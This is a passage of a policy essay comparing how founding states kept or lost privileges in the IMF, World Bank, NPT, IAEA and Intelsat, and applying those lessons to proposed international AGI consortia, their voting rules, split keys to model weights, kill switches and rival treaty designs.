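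| World Bank | Votes by shareholding, with a high threshold for amendments | Share review every five years since 2010 | United States, for amendments | Many other lenders | Under 45 for votes; veto on amendments kept |
| IAEA Board | Seats for the "most advanced" | General review of the Statute on the agenda in 1961 | No single state | Few, since the NPT requires IAEA inspections | No clear fall in 66 |
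| NPT | Legal status fixed by date | Conference in 1995 on extending the treaty | Each nuclear-weapon state and each party on the IAEA Board | Staying out or leaving, at a high price for most | No fall in 56 |
| Intelsat | American majority and management | Report due by 1969, then a conference | United States, by letting the interim rules run on | Weak in 1964, stronger by 1970 | 9 for votes; 15 for management |

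### Four explanations

Outside options account well for Intelsat's later history. COMSAT's share, which was tied to its use of the system, had fallen to 23 percent by 1985, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* traces the consortium's privatisation to competition from private satellites and undersea cables. But the members agreed to cap the American vote in 1971, when these rivals hardly existed. Forethought notes that Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. In 1971 the Europeans had a rocket under development and plans for regional satellites, so their leverage came from expected rivals. Lipscy's theory can allow for this, but an expected rival is harder to measure than an existing one.

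The NPT is also hard to explain with this theory. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal, but the five nuclear-weapon states still have the treaty's only privileged status. Most other parties would be much worse off if they left, since their neighbours might follow. India gained access to nuclear trade in 2008, but this did not change the treaty's two classes of members.

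A deadline gives members other than the founders a chance to bargain, but they also need leverage. Intelsat's founders called its first rules interim and set a date for reporting on new ones. The NPT also had a deadline, but in 1995 its parties made the treaty permanent because the non-nuclear states feared a lapse as much as the five nuclear powers did. The Fund and the Bank hold reviews every five years, and several have ended with no shift in votes.

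Amendment clauses help explain why the five permanent members of the Security Council still have a veto. But the United States could have blocked change in Intelsat too, because the interim rules stayed in force until the members replaced them, and its privileges there still faded. At the IAEA, no state can block an amendment alone, yet nine of the ten members designated "most advanced" in 1957 still held seats on that basis in 2023. A veto over amendments is therefore neither necessary for a privilege to last nor enough to guarantee it.

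Members can also get around an amendment clause by leaving together. Changing the rules of the International Sugar Council took 75 percent of the votes, so its importing members, led by Britain and the United States, could block changes. In 1968 the exporting countries secured a new agreement that needed ratification only by countries with 60 percent of exporters' votes and 50 percent of importers' votes. Britain joined with a smaller share of the votes, and the United States stayed out. Powerful members used the same method in the 1990s, when the United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada moved to the new World Trade Organization and withdrew from the old trade agreement. Other countries had to accept the whole package or lose their guaranteed access to the largest markets. This method works only if enough members are willing to move, and it is hard to see how it could work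 for the Security Council without the permanent members.

The founders' loss of interest explains the end of Intelsat better than it explains the end of American control. President Reagan decided in November 1984 that the national interest required satellite systems separate from Intelsat. Under President Clinton, the White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services* discussed options for restructuring the consortium, including privatisation. But American negotiators were still fighting for COMSAT's role in 1971, two years before the American majority ended. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, yet they have not offered to give up their seats. Lipscy quotes Charles Tannock, a British member of the European Parliament, who called the seat "one of the most important things that we can have".

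The history of the Security Council and the IMF can't show whether amendment rules or a lack of alternatives matters more, because in both institutions at least one member can block reform and no rival could replace the institution. The World Bank comes closest to separating the two explanations, because the United States can block amendments there but borrowers and donors have many alternatives. The American share of the Bank's votes fell by about half, but the United States kept its veto over amendments because members raised the majority needed to pass them. This suggests that outside options affect voting shares and amendment rules protect the veto. However, the American share of the IMF's votes also fell by about half without comparable competition, partly because the United States wanted to pay less.

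Intelsat's scheduled conference also took place while Europe's leverage was growing. Without the conference, the Europeans might have forced a new bargain a few years later, or left and built their own system.

### Two promised renegotiations

Intelsat's members negotiated their definitive arrangements within seven years of its founding, but UN members have never held the Charter review that small states hoped for in 1945. In both cases, the founders had offered a later review to make an unequal bargain acceptable. In both, the old rules stayed in force until new ones took effect, and the privileged states could refuse the new ones. Formal blocking power therefore cannot explain why only Intelsat held its conference.

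Part of the difference comes from the wording. The interim agreement required the United States to call a conference, while the Charter required the Assembly only to consider calling one.

The founders' need for the other members probably mattered more. In 1969 the United States still wanted the other members' ground stations and telephone traffic, and their money for its space programme. In 1955 the permanent members needed much less from the others. The Charter already bound every UN member and had no expiry date, and sixteen more states joined that December on the existing terms.

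Those who wanted change in Intelsat also agreed on more than UN Charter reformers did. Most wanted a smaller American vote and a staff of their own, and they could settle the rest by bargaining over numbers and dates. Charter reformers have never agreed on who should gain a seat, and Cold War rivalry made a review of the Charter even harder. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed.

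### New banks and regional funds

In the 2010s the rising powers began to build the outside options that Lipscy's theory describes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa opened the New Development Bank, often called the BRICS bank, in 2015. The China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in January 2016. Its 57 founding members included Britain, France and Germany, but the United States and Japan stayed out.

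The AIIB and the BRICS bank both gave their founders privileges. China has about 26 percent of the votes in the AIIB, and major decisions need 75 percent, so China can block them alone, as the United States can in the IMF. The five founders of the BRICS bank have equal shares and no veto, but its rules keep their combined vote at 55 percent or more no matter how many states join. The limit on newcomers' quotas similarly protected the American majority in early Intelsat.

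It has been harder for regional monetary funds to become independent of the IMF. Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund in 1997 but dropped the idea after the United States and the IMF opposed it. East Asian governments later built a 240-billion-dollar pool of emergency credit, the Chiang Mai Initiative, but a member can draw only 40 percent of its allotment without an IMF programme. No member drew on it even during the 2020 pandemic. The BRICS states' 100-billion-dollar reserve arrangement has a similar rule with a 30 percent limit. Creditors in these funds rely on the IMF to set and enforce conditions, which supports Lipscy's view that the IMF is hard to replace.

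The new bodies may have hurried Congress, which approved the IMF's 2010 package in December 2015, a few weeks before the AIIB opened. But governments had agreed on those terms three years before China proposed its bank. Since 2015, the World Bank's members have agreed to raise China's shareholding once, by 1.3 points in 2018, while the Fund's members have not agreed to shift any votes. Nordquist and Christoph attribute the resistance in both institutions to the United States and Japan, which want to remain the two largest shareholders. Lipscy would predict this difference between the Bank and the Fund, but a single shift of 1.3 points is weak evidence.

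A rival institution can also reduce the pressure for reform. Lipscy thinks the United States should welcome the AIIB because it gives China a peaceful way to gain influence and prestige. If he is right, China may also care less about its votes in the World Bank.

Countries have gained votes more reliably when the existing powers needed their money. Oil exporters gained IMF quotas in 1976 after the Fund had borrowed from them, and Japan used its aid contributions to gain votes in the 1980s. In 2010, several European countries were turning to the Fund for loans, and European governments wanted to double its resources. Emerging economies would agree only if they got more votes, which came largely from Europe. The United States kept its veto each time.

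### Too few cases

Six cases are too few to rank four explanations, especially since the United States helped found all six institutions. The cases are also not independent, since the NPT relies on the IAEA for inspections and the Fund and the Bank share most of their members. All six are prominent bodies that lasted for decades. Including the League, which members could and did leave, might make outside options look more important.

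Explanations based on outside options can also easily become circular, because if voting shares have not changed, one can always conclude that the alternatives were poor. To avoid this, researchers would have to assess the alternatives before looking at the votes, and do so across many more institutions. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), which compares voting power in more than 60 organisations since 1920, finds that IMF votes cost low-income countries 26 times as much as they cost rich ones, relative to the size of their economies. With data on that scale, researchers could check whether voting shares change faster after a rival appears.

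## What would an Intelsat for AGI give its founders?

Intelsat's dominant founder gave up more than any other, yet some researchers now propose the consortium as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can. Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Rose Hadshar made the historical case in March 2025, in the study of Intelsat published by Forethought, which researches the arrival of very advanced AI. MacAskill then set out a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents the design as work in progress, expects many of its details to be wrong, and does not plan to continue this line of research.

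### Why Intelsat

Earlier proposals for a joint AI project usually looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think neither fits well, because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat quickly developed a technology that was both commercial and strategically important. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute this speed to the American government's urgency, the small number of negotiators, and interim rules that postponed the hardest disagreements. They also argue that the United States and its allies both did better than they would have if the Americans had acted alone.

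The comparison is weakest on enforcement. Intelsat had no serious competitors at first because the United States controlled the rockets. Private companies are developing AGI and own almost all the specialised chips, so governments would have to take control of an existing industry. Forethought notes this difference, and also that AGI's greater military importance would make governments reluctant to share it. Forethought suggests limiting full membership to close allies.

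Allies could also bargain harder over AGI than the Europeans could over Intelsat in 1964. The United States needed no foreign technology for its satellites, but its AI companies depend on chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Negotiations might take longer, since Europe's weakness was one reason the Intelsat talks went so fast.

MacAskill and Hadshar did not claim that a joint project was desirable, only that Intelsat was a good model if governments wanted one.

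### Who would own what

The 2026 design has nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because they are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is just as important to that supply chain, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

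| Holder | Share of equity | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Not clear |
| Later investors, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked a member or trained very large models without permission. Such countries could buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would be cut off from AI-related trade.

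The project would divide half of the reserved 10 percent equally among countries in good standing and the other half by population. If nearly every country qualified, India would get the most, about 0.9 percent by a rough calculation. The board of governors would include only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, so no country would get a seat from its reserved share alone. The note doesn't specify how the eight smaller founders would split their 15 percent. If they split it by size of economy, New Zealand would get about 0.2 percent, also too little for a seat.

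Equity brings a share of the profits as well as votes. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project, so the founders would own two thirds of a near-monopoly.

### Counting the votes

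Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan as "letting the US call the shots day to day" while giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions.

Those major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty attached to the note lists nine, including which company builds the AI, what limits to put on the principles that govern its behaviour, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and whether to amend the treaty. The other members together could never have more than 48 percent of the votes, so the United States could block any of these decisions.

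Companies and individuals may own shares but not vote, so each share they buy gives the voting countries more weight. The note gives no figures for this effect, so those below are calculated from its percentages.

| Who buys the 23 percent for sale | United States | Eight other founders | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% |
| Companies and individuals | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
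| Companies and individuals, if the reserved 10 percent carries no votes | 77.6% | 22.4% | None |

If private investors bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two thirds, and could pass major decisions alone as well as block them. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of these shares. Countries would need to buy only a little more than one of the 23 percentage points to take the United States below two thirds, or more than eleven if the reserved 10 percent carried no votes.

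Early Intelsat did not have this problem because important decisions required the largest member's votes plus 12.5, so the United States could never pass one alone, however large its share.

As another safeguard, the main text of the note also requires two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty leaves this out and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, since the draft is a plain-English sketch, but the requirement determines whether the other eight founders have any real power.

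| | Draft treaty: two thirds of votes | Main text: two thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| Can the United States block a major decision alone? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it pass one alone? | Yes, if it holds two thirds of the votes | No, it needs five other founders |
| What can the other eight stop if countries buy the 23 percent? | Nothing by themselves; they need over 18 more points from other countries | Any four of them can stop a major decision |
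| What can they stop if private investors buy it? | Nothing, even with every other country's support | Any four of them can stop a major decision |

Under the main text, four small founders with perhaps 5 percent of the equity between them could stop the project from deploying a model. Under the draft treaty, the United States could in some circumstances rewrite the treaty, including the clause that sets the shares, over the objections of every other member. The IMF requires every member's consent to change certain rules, but the draft protects no clause in this way.

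Neither version lets the eight start anything. If they wanted to slow the project and the United States did not, they could refuse to approve the next deployment, but they could not stop the next training run unless the members treated it as a major decision. The list in the draft does not mention training runs or budgets.

### Checks that do not depend on votes

Votes would matter little if the United States took over the data centres once they contained an AGI. The design therefore includes physical and technical safeguards.

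MacAskill proposes putting half of the computing power in the United States, because that would make the project more attractive to Washington and because electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there. The other half would be in other founding countries.

The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the note with fuller footnotes, suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. For example, if the key to the weights is 7, three people could each be given the height of the line y = 7 + 3x at x = 1, 2 or 3, which is 10, 13 or 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find 7 where it crosses the vertical axis. One person cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the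 axis anywhere. If nine founders each held one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, any six could recover the key but no five could.

If each founder held one piece, the United States would need five others to unlock the weights, but six of the others could unlock them without the United States, something they could never do by voting. Washington would probably insist on a piece that was always required to unlock the weights.

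Splitting the key protects stored weights better than weights in use. A model has to be decrypted to run, and half the computers would be on American soil. Whoever controlled the building might be able to copy the weights unless the chips prevented it. The note proposes splitting the key only "if technically feasible".

The last safeguard is kill switches for the data centres, which the leaders of all the founding countries could use. If any one of them could act alone, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than its votes could give it. But a switch could only stop the project, not steer it, and a government that used one would destroy its own investment, so it would probably keep the switch for an emergency. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept these switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own, which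 would leave the American ones running.

### Why anyone would sign

According to the note, the plan should appeal to Washington because it "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controls. The United States would also share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. If that were not enough, the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, close their markets or build their own AGI, which the note calls an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker that broke an American near-monopoly. MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate, as the Europeans did in 1964.

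He admits that many of these threats are far from likely today. He thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was near and might soon lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If American leaders instead expected only another technology like electricity, they would care more about sharing the cost. He considers this second case more likely, although it makes an agreement less likely.

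The other founders would join mainly because they might otherwise face an American project in which they had no say. As with the trade agreements that Lloyd Gruber studied, their joining would not mean that they thought the terms were fair.

MacAskill calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions. By a rough count, the nine founders have a little over 9 percent of the world's people and would hold 67 percent of the equity.

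Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which MacAskill also wrote with Hadshar, defends the narrow membership less apologetically. It argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while extending the coalition to the whole world multiplies it only by another ten to a hundred or so. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. The first argument treats people as a sample of moral opinions, and does not address the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

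The same note argues for weighting votes and fixing the weights. If every country had an equal vote, people in about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. Votes based on population could reward the country whose population grew fastest, and AGI might make very fast growth possible, for example by creating digital citizens. The note acknowledges that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate.

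The rules would therefore be interim. The draft treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. MacAskill and Hadshar think people would design better permanent rules later, after more thought and with the help of AI.

### The power-grab objection

Some critics called the plan dystopian because it would give one American-led project control over superintelligence and shut down its competitors. In a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension", but said the realistic alternative would probably be a project run by the United States alone, which he considers much more worrying. He argued that any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition, but five would be unlikely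 to all do so, and that each would want the AI's principles to forbid helping anyone stage a coup.

This answer depends on the other founders being able to block changes to those principles. They could under the main text, but under the draft treaty the United States might be able to change the principles alone, which would remove the protection in the case MacAskill fears most. The requirement for six founders is therefore essential to his argument.

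He is less sure how the plan compares with private development under regulation. Since writing the note, he has also become more hesitant about any international project. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only moderately when AI takes it over, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what their users intend.

### What governments have done

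No government had taken up the plan by early December 2026. That year's agreements dealt with rules, testing and access, and none set up a shared AGI project with the United States.

At a lunch with G7 leaders in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules, but nothing binding came of it (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). The same month, the United States expanded Pax Silica, its group of partner countries on AI and chip supply (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation, a body for AI cooperation and governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

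In September, leaders of about twenty countries asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed certain thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, four of MacAskill's eight smaller founders, signed the call. The United States did not (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026).

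The United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative in October, but it concerned AI for science and researchers' access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). In November, six governments and a group of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

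The closest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which the French presidency announced on 2 December in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries are behind the non-profit laboratory, which will have public computing time and 800 million euros of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over a billion euros and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

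The laboratory is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, so it looks more like an early "Airbus for AGI" than an Intelsat. It is still a small bargaining threat. MacAskill's note projects that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, about a thousand times the laboratory's initial funding.

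## Would the founders of an AGI consortium keep their privileges?

Will MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI consortium sets a deadline for members to replace its interim rules, but it also gives the United States enough votes to reject any replacement. Intelsat's members were in much the same position in 1969, and they still ended the American majority. The other members of an AGI consortium might do the same if they gained bargaining power over time, as the Europeans did in Intelsat. But they could instead lose bargaining power, because AGI might make the leading country less dependent on them.

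### The case that they would fade

A fixed date brought Intelsat's members into negotiations in 1969. According to Forethought, American negotiators accepted the date because they cared most about early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and expected their lead to shrink anyway. Washington might make a similar trade over AGI, giving up some later influence to control the first important choices.

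The allies would also start with more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964. American AI companies still depend on foreign chipmaking, and MacAskill's plan would spread the data centres and the key to the model weights among the founders. If these arrangements lasted until the deadline, the other founders could refuse to host the next data centre or unlock the next model until they got better terms. This is an inference from the design. MacAskill proposes the safeguards as protection against an American takeover, not as bargaining tools.

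The allies could also threaten to build their own AGI. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Carnegie Endowment researcher Anton Leicht estimates that a rival project would cost about 500 billion dollars over four years, more than half of it for about three million advanced chips and their data centres. The project's core members would be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht wrote in June, after the US government had used export controls to temporarily shut down a leading American model, cutting off allies as a side effect. He says readers can treat the proposal either as a plan or as a demonstration that it could never work. But Europe's rocket gave the Europeans leverage over Intelsat while it was still unfinished, so a partly built AGI project might give the allies leverage too.

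### The case that they would last

Members of the consortium would give up the right to build a rival. Under MacAskill's draft, they would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would have to accept oversight to check that the model could not automate much AI research. Intelsat's interim rules also aimed at a single global system, but they did not stop members from developing rockets or designing satellites. An effective ban on outside training would prevent the kind of competition that later loosened American control of Intelsat. MacAskill could hardly drop the ban, because he wants the developers to have a temporary monopoly so that they can slow down at dangerous moments.

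A member might not gain much influence by threatening to leave either. The Intelsat agreement published by the UK Foreign Office let any member leave on three months' notice, after settling its debts, and the remaining members divided its quota in proportion to their own. If all fifteen Western European members had left in 1964, the American share would have risen from 61 to about 88 percent. Their departure would still have hurt the United States, which needed their telephone traffic and ground stations. Under the same rule, a member's departure from an AGI consortium would hurt the others only if they still needed its chips, machines or money.

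A lead in AGI, unlike the American lead in satellites, might also grow. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe how the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. The project's board would control how its AI behaved. If that AI rapidly produced superintelligence, the board might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. They call this speculative and say it depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how much the project needs outsiders. If it happened, the United States would have little reason to trade votes for foreign help. Forethought accepts that Washington may be less willing to promise to give up influence later if it expects its dominance to grow.

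The allies' hold on chips could also weaken before AGI arrives. Forethought notes that it would end if the United States built its own chip industry or already owned enough chips. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* contains a similar warning that the United States will rebuild factory capacity at home if its allies do not modernise their factories. Joining the consortium could speed up the allies' loss of leverage, because one benefit MacAskill proposes for Washington is a commitment from its partners to supply a certain number of chips.

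The deadline might therefore come when the other members were weakest. If AGI arrived in 2032, permanent rules would be due by 2037, after the project had used AGI for five years. The allies would probably get better terms before AGI, but the plan deliberately leaves the permanent rules until afterwards. The United States might also influence when the five years began. The draft's list of major decisions does not include appointing the expert committee that would judge whether AGI had arrived, so an American majority could presumably choose its members. The final limit of 2045 would still apply.

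### The differences from satellites

Forethought concedes that AGI would have far more military value than communications satellites, which would probably make privileges last longer. The United States was able to put its military communications on separate satellites and bargain over Intelsat as a mainly commercial system. The military uses of a general-purpose AI would be harder to separate, though Forethought hopes that AI itself could help monitor them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points to the aftermath of the Manhattan Project. The United States had agreed during the war to continue full cooperation with Britain on atomic energy, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946.

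AGI would also be worth far more than satellite communications. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could enlarge the AI market enormously. It argues that this makes an agreement easier to reach, since even a small share would be valuable. For the same reason, allies might accept a small share of the votes at the start, and the United States would have more to lose by giving up control later. Intelsat's members reduced this difficulty by capping the American vote at 40 percent without capping American ownership. An AGI consortium could likewise let the United States keep its share of the profits while it lost votes.

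American dependence on allies, by contrast, favours the other members, at least while it lasts.

It is less clear how private companies' leading role in AI would affect the founders' privileges. A company hired to build AGI might fight to keep the contract, as COMSAT fought to keep managing Intelsat, and it would start with much more expertise than the governments supervising it.

### If nobody agrees on permanent rules

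Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, and the United States wanted to keep them as long as it could. In its report to the 1969 conference, the governing committee had to consider making them permanent.

MacAskill's draft provides only that members will make definitive arrangements by the deadline, with no rule for what happens if they fail. Governments would probably treat the interim rules as still in force, because missing a deadline for negotiations does not normally end a treaty. The United States would then keep its majority and veto by waiting.

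The treaty could instead include a sunset clause, which would end the interim rules on the deadline unless members had agreed on new ones. This seems to favour the smaller members, but whether it does depends on how well each side would do alone. Suppose the project yields 100 points of benefit a year, and the interim rules give 60 to the United States and 40 to the other members. Suppose also that the two sides split any gains from an agreement equally, a common assumption in bargaining theory.

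| What happens if talks fail | United States without a deal | Others without a deal | Gain from a deal | Result of the talks (United States / others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rules continue | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 / 40 |
| Rules end, and the United States still needs the others' chips | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 / 45 |
| Rules end, and the United States no longer needs them | 70 | 5 | 25 | 82.5 / 17.5 |

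In this example, a sunset clause gives the other members 5 more points if the United States still needs them, but they lose more than half of their benefits if it does not. Allies that expect the American lead to grow should therefore prefer to keep the interim rules, even though those rules favour the United States.

A sunset clause could also endanger everyone. If the whole treaty lapsed, so would the ban on outside training, and countries might start racing one another just as the technology became most powerful. Members could avoid this by keeping the ban in force and replacing only the voting rules. The treaty might, for example, cut the American vote to 40 percent on the deadline unless members agreed otherwise. To end the American veto, it would also need a rule like Intelsat's, which let nearly all the governors together overrule the largest member. The United States would have to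 accept these terms at the start, when it could still refuse to sign. It might accept them if it wanted a quick agreement as much as it did in 1964.

Another proposal in Forethought's series is for the United States to halt frontier AI development for one month when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, and to call other countries together to draft treaties. The halt would give Washington a reason to finish the talks, which a set date alone does not. But Intelsat's members took 27 months to reach an agreement on satellites. Forethought is also unsure whether the plan could be enforced.

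None of these clauses would work if one government could seize the project and ignore the treaty. The kill switches and the divided key would therefore matter more at the deadline than before it.

### Would a project run by one country be worse?

If the United States built AGI alone, its government would hold all the formal power. Forethought thinks this would be less legitimate than a joint project, less likely to produce a formal agreement to share the benefits, and more likely to lead to a dictatorship. It concedes that a joint project would probably be more bureaucratic and harder to keep secure.

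MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate the risk of dictatorship with a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20 percent. If four leaders would have to conspire, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

The answer depends on how many governments would really have to agree. If a major decision needs six of the nine founders, including the United States, the chance that enough of them have such leaders is about 0.2 percent. If the United States could pass the decision alone, as MacAskill's draft treaty would sometimes allow, the risk would be back at 20 percent. The model also assumes that the leaders' ambitions are unrelated, but a commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's note objected that voters often have more in common with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so several democracies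 could fail together.

Forethought also prefers a joint project to private companies under regulation, though less confidently. A monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time for safety, but it could also concentrate power and slow innovation.

### Companies and laboratories

Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to ordinary companies whose shares investors anywhere could buy, which he calls open global investment. Founders and early investors could keep shares with extra votes. The country where a company was based, probably the United States, could tax it, regulate it and restrict its exports. Foreigners could increase their influence by buying shares, without amending a treaty. Bostrom also thinks American property law would protect foreign shareholders better than a treaty would, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, whereas Congress can override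 a treaty with a later law.

A government can control a company without taking its property. Foreign shareholders' votes could not have stopped the export controls that Washington imposed in June 2026. Some critics object that Bostrom's model would bring enormous wealth to people who, in their view, have already made the world more dangerous by founding or funding AI companies. The founders' privileges would be easier to erode if several companies competed, but the model also allows for a single licensed company, which would have the same protection from rivals as MacAskill's consortium.

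A laboratory modelled on CERN would give its founders fewer formal privileges, since each CERN member state has one vote. The country that hosted the computers and the governments that paid most would still have influence, as the United States had in UNICEF. Bostrom argues that such a laboratory would need huge public funding, might move too slowly to compete, and could hardly prevent spying by its multinational staff. It would also need a separate agreement to stop its members from running their own projects. The United States would probably refuse equal votes, as it did for satellites.

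Leicht's coalition of middle powers would also create new founding privileges. He would give later funders guaranteed access to the models but not full votes, so the core members could decide quickly. He also wants members to be unable to take back most of their contributions if they leave. This would help the coalition resist American offers to individual members, but it would also weaken the threat of leaving, which unhappy members might need to change the rules.

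### Inspectors instead of builders

An international body could also inspect AI projects without building AGI itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, a treaty like the NPT and a US-led partnership of allies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such proposals, reports that critics often cite the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement. Supporters can answer that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its inspections later became much more intrusive.

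IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an AI inspectorate would need something just as concrete to check. The paper also criticises the nuclear system because the five permanent Security Council members have weapons they deny to others. An AI inspectorate would repeat that inequality if it let today's leaders keep their strongest models and stopped everyone else from building equivalents.

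*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty to limit AI training and monitor chips. The institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

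The ban would also apply to the founders, so the treaty would have no equivalent of the nuclear-weapon states. Countries whose companies already owned the best models would still have an advantage, because people could keep using existing AI. The founders' more obvious privilege would be control of the treaty. Its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China. Neither could outvote the other, so each would have a veto in practice. Together they would presumably decide which countries could join them on the council. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could adapt the rules quickly. They concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

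### A UN project, and the countries outside the nine

Forethought thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate than its own plan and more likely to include China. But it considers such a project less feasible, expects it to make more concessions to authoritarian governments, and worries that disputes in the Security Council could paralyse it. If the Council ran the project, its five permanent members could veto decisions. Giving control to the General Assembly, where each state has an equal vote, would make American participation unlikely.

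The UN is still far from running a project of this kind. In July 2026 all 193 member states took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a later expert discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks too abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

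Critics outside the nine proposed founders have mostly objected to Western leadership of AI governance in general, rather than to MacAskill's plan. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* (2026) notes that most signatories of a prominent letter from experts that summer worked at American or European institutions. At about the same time, China and 28 other countries were founding their own AI organisation.

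The UN's scientific panel concluded that countries are unequal in their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as in their access to it. MacAskill's plan would do much more to widen access than to share influence. The NPT offered states without nuclear weapons a similar deal, which India refused as discriminatory. India might refuse to join a consortium for the same reason, since its reserved share would be less than 1 percent of the project.

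Access to AI may matter more to some governments than votes. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A consortium could win over some of these governments with cheap services and money, but its limit on training would stop them from developing the most advanced models themselves. They can raise the subject again in New York in May 2027, at the last session the General Assembly has authorised so far.
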